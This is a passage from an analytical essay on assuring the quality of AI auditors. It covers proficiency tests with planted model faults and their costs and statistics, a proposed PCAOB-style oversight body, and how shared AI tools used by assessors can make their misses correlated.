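| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Firm A missed no faults, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Firm B's two misses could well be the same fault in two near copies, in which case B has a blind spot that training might fix. Firm C also made only two mistakes, but both came from judging near copies differently, so its verdicts depend on luck and it needs a more fixed procedure. A single overall score would have hidden these differences.

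The scheme owner should combine the results of several rounds before revoking a firm's accreditation, though it could ask for improvements after the first. A firm that finds 70% of such faults on average has a 42% chance of finding at least five of six in one round. Over three rounds, its chance of finding at least 15 of 18 is only 16%, while a firm that finds 90% on average would do so nine times out of ten.

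If a firm spent 40 hours on each version and its staff cost $200 an hour, a round would cost the firm $80,000 plus computing. That is between 13% and 27% of the price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit of one advanced system. Ten firms would together spend $800,000, and the examiner would have to prepare new versions each time. Tests on an open model also can't show whether a firm can assess a leading developer's newest model. To test that, the developer would have to plant faults in its own model and give every firm deep access to it, which few developers would do unless the scheme required it.

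Firms would have good reason to train for the test. They could learn to recognise signs that the examiner had altered a model, without understanding what the alteration did. The examiner should therefore retrain the clean versions too, in harmless ways and to a similar degree. It should also introduce new types of fault each year, and it should choose which employees take part so that a firm can't keep a special team for tests.

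Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors add "canary data", distinctive text with no other purpose, to their test material. If a model later reproduces the text, the test was probably in its training data. An examiner could use the same method to detect whether a firm's own AI tools had learned the answers.

### A regulator for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It could also fine auditors, revoke their credentials or refer serious cases for enforcement. They suggest that one way to inspect an audit is to have a separate auditor repeat it with equivalent access. That second auditor would examine the AI system itself, whereas PCAOB inspectors work mostly from the original auditor's file.

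Laws take time, so they also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, at least quarterly. These would include inter-rater reliability for auditors who work from the same evidence. That is worth publishing, but it doesn't show what each auditor fails to look for, since two auditors given the same file will both miss a fault that isn't in it. The reports should therefore also include reliability for auditors who each gather their own evidence.

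Either figure would be hard to estimate from the few dozen real audits of leading developers each year. Repeating three audits would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues give. Even if both auditors agreed in all three cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 37%. Proficiency tests would supply many more comparisons for less money, since every firm would judge every version.

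The PCAOB is expensive. In 2025 it had net operating revenue of $376 million and inspected more than 200 firms and 880 audits, according to Accounting Today. If it spent about as much as it received, the staff who registered and inspected firms cost roughly $160,000 or more per audit inspected. An AI body could be much smaller, but 20 specialists at $250,000 each would still cost $5 million a year.

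Finding those 20 people may be harder than paying them. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so each inspector the oversight body hired would leave one fewer person to do audits. The new inspectors would also spend much of their time judging former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, as auditors. Academics could also help the oversight body, particularly by building test cases, which takes technical skill but little auditing experience.

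Brundage and colleagues would protect the body from capture by giving it several sources of money, appointing many of its board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that political pressure deserves as much attention as pressure from industry. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The PCAOB has since lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Several governments would be harder to pressure than one, but they might take years to agree on a standard, and each could still refuse to recognise the body's decisions.

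Secrecy would be a problem too. American law keeps most of the PCAOB's inspection process confidential. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls become public only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months, which gives it a good reason to act. Inspection reports also replace clients' names with labels such as "Issuer A". Such labels would not hide an AI developer's identity if its auditor had only four clients. One compromise would be to give regulators the unedited findings immediately and publish what the auditor missed once the developer had fixed the fault.

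### Whether AI tools make assessors more alike

Assessors increasingly have AI tools. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) treats AI as a tool, not an assessor. AI may search documents and logs, draft working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for reports. It should not decide whether a merchant meets a requirement, interpret complex requirements, carry out on-site inspections or authorise the release of a report. The lead assessor and the firm remain responsible for the result.

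The council tells firms to test their tools against known benchmarks and compare the tools' results with manual work. Someone who did not build the tool should validate it. Clients should know about the tool and consent before the assessor uses it on their data. If a merchant uses AI to monitor its own compliance, the assessor can't rely on the AI's conclusions and must examine the evidence independently.

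The council says AI can help make assessments more consistent, which is plausible for some tasks. If ten assessors each read a different 200 of a merchant's 5,000 log files, they will notice different problems. A tool that reads all 5,000 gives them the same starting point. They may still disagree about which problems matter, just as some payment scanners detected an exposed database and passed the shop anyway.

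AI tools also make reviewing reports less useful. A careless firm can now generate a fluent report with a paragraph of explanation for every requirement. Since a model can word each report differently, reviewers will find fewer of the copied passages that used to reveal rubber-stamping.

A tool that many firms share can weaken re-performance. Suppose assessors working by hand each miss 20% of faults, independently. A second assessor then misses a fifth of what the first missed, so 4% of faults go undetected. Now suppose everyone adopts a tool that misses only 10% and accepts its results. A second assessment with the same tool finds nothing new, so 10% of faults go undetected. The two assessors would agree perfectly, so their published inter-rater reliability would look excellent. A supplier with access to the same tool could also fix only the faults the tool detects.

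The scheme owner should therefore require assessors to record which tools and versions they used, and ask whoever repeats an assessment to use a different tool or work by hand. It could also use the proficiency test to measure the effect of a popular tool. Each firm would assess half of the versions with the tool and half without it, and the examiner would vary which half. If the tool brought the firms' verdicts closer together and they missed fewer faults, it would be worth recommending. If the verdicts converged but every firm missed the same faults, the examiner would know which faults the tool fails to catch.
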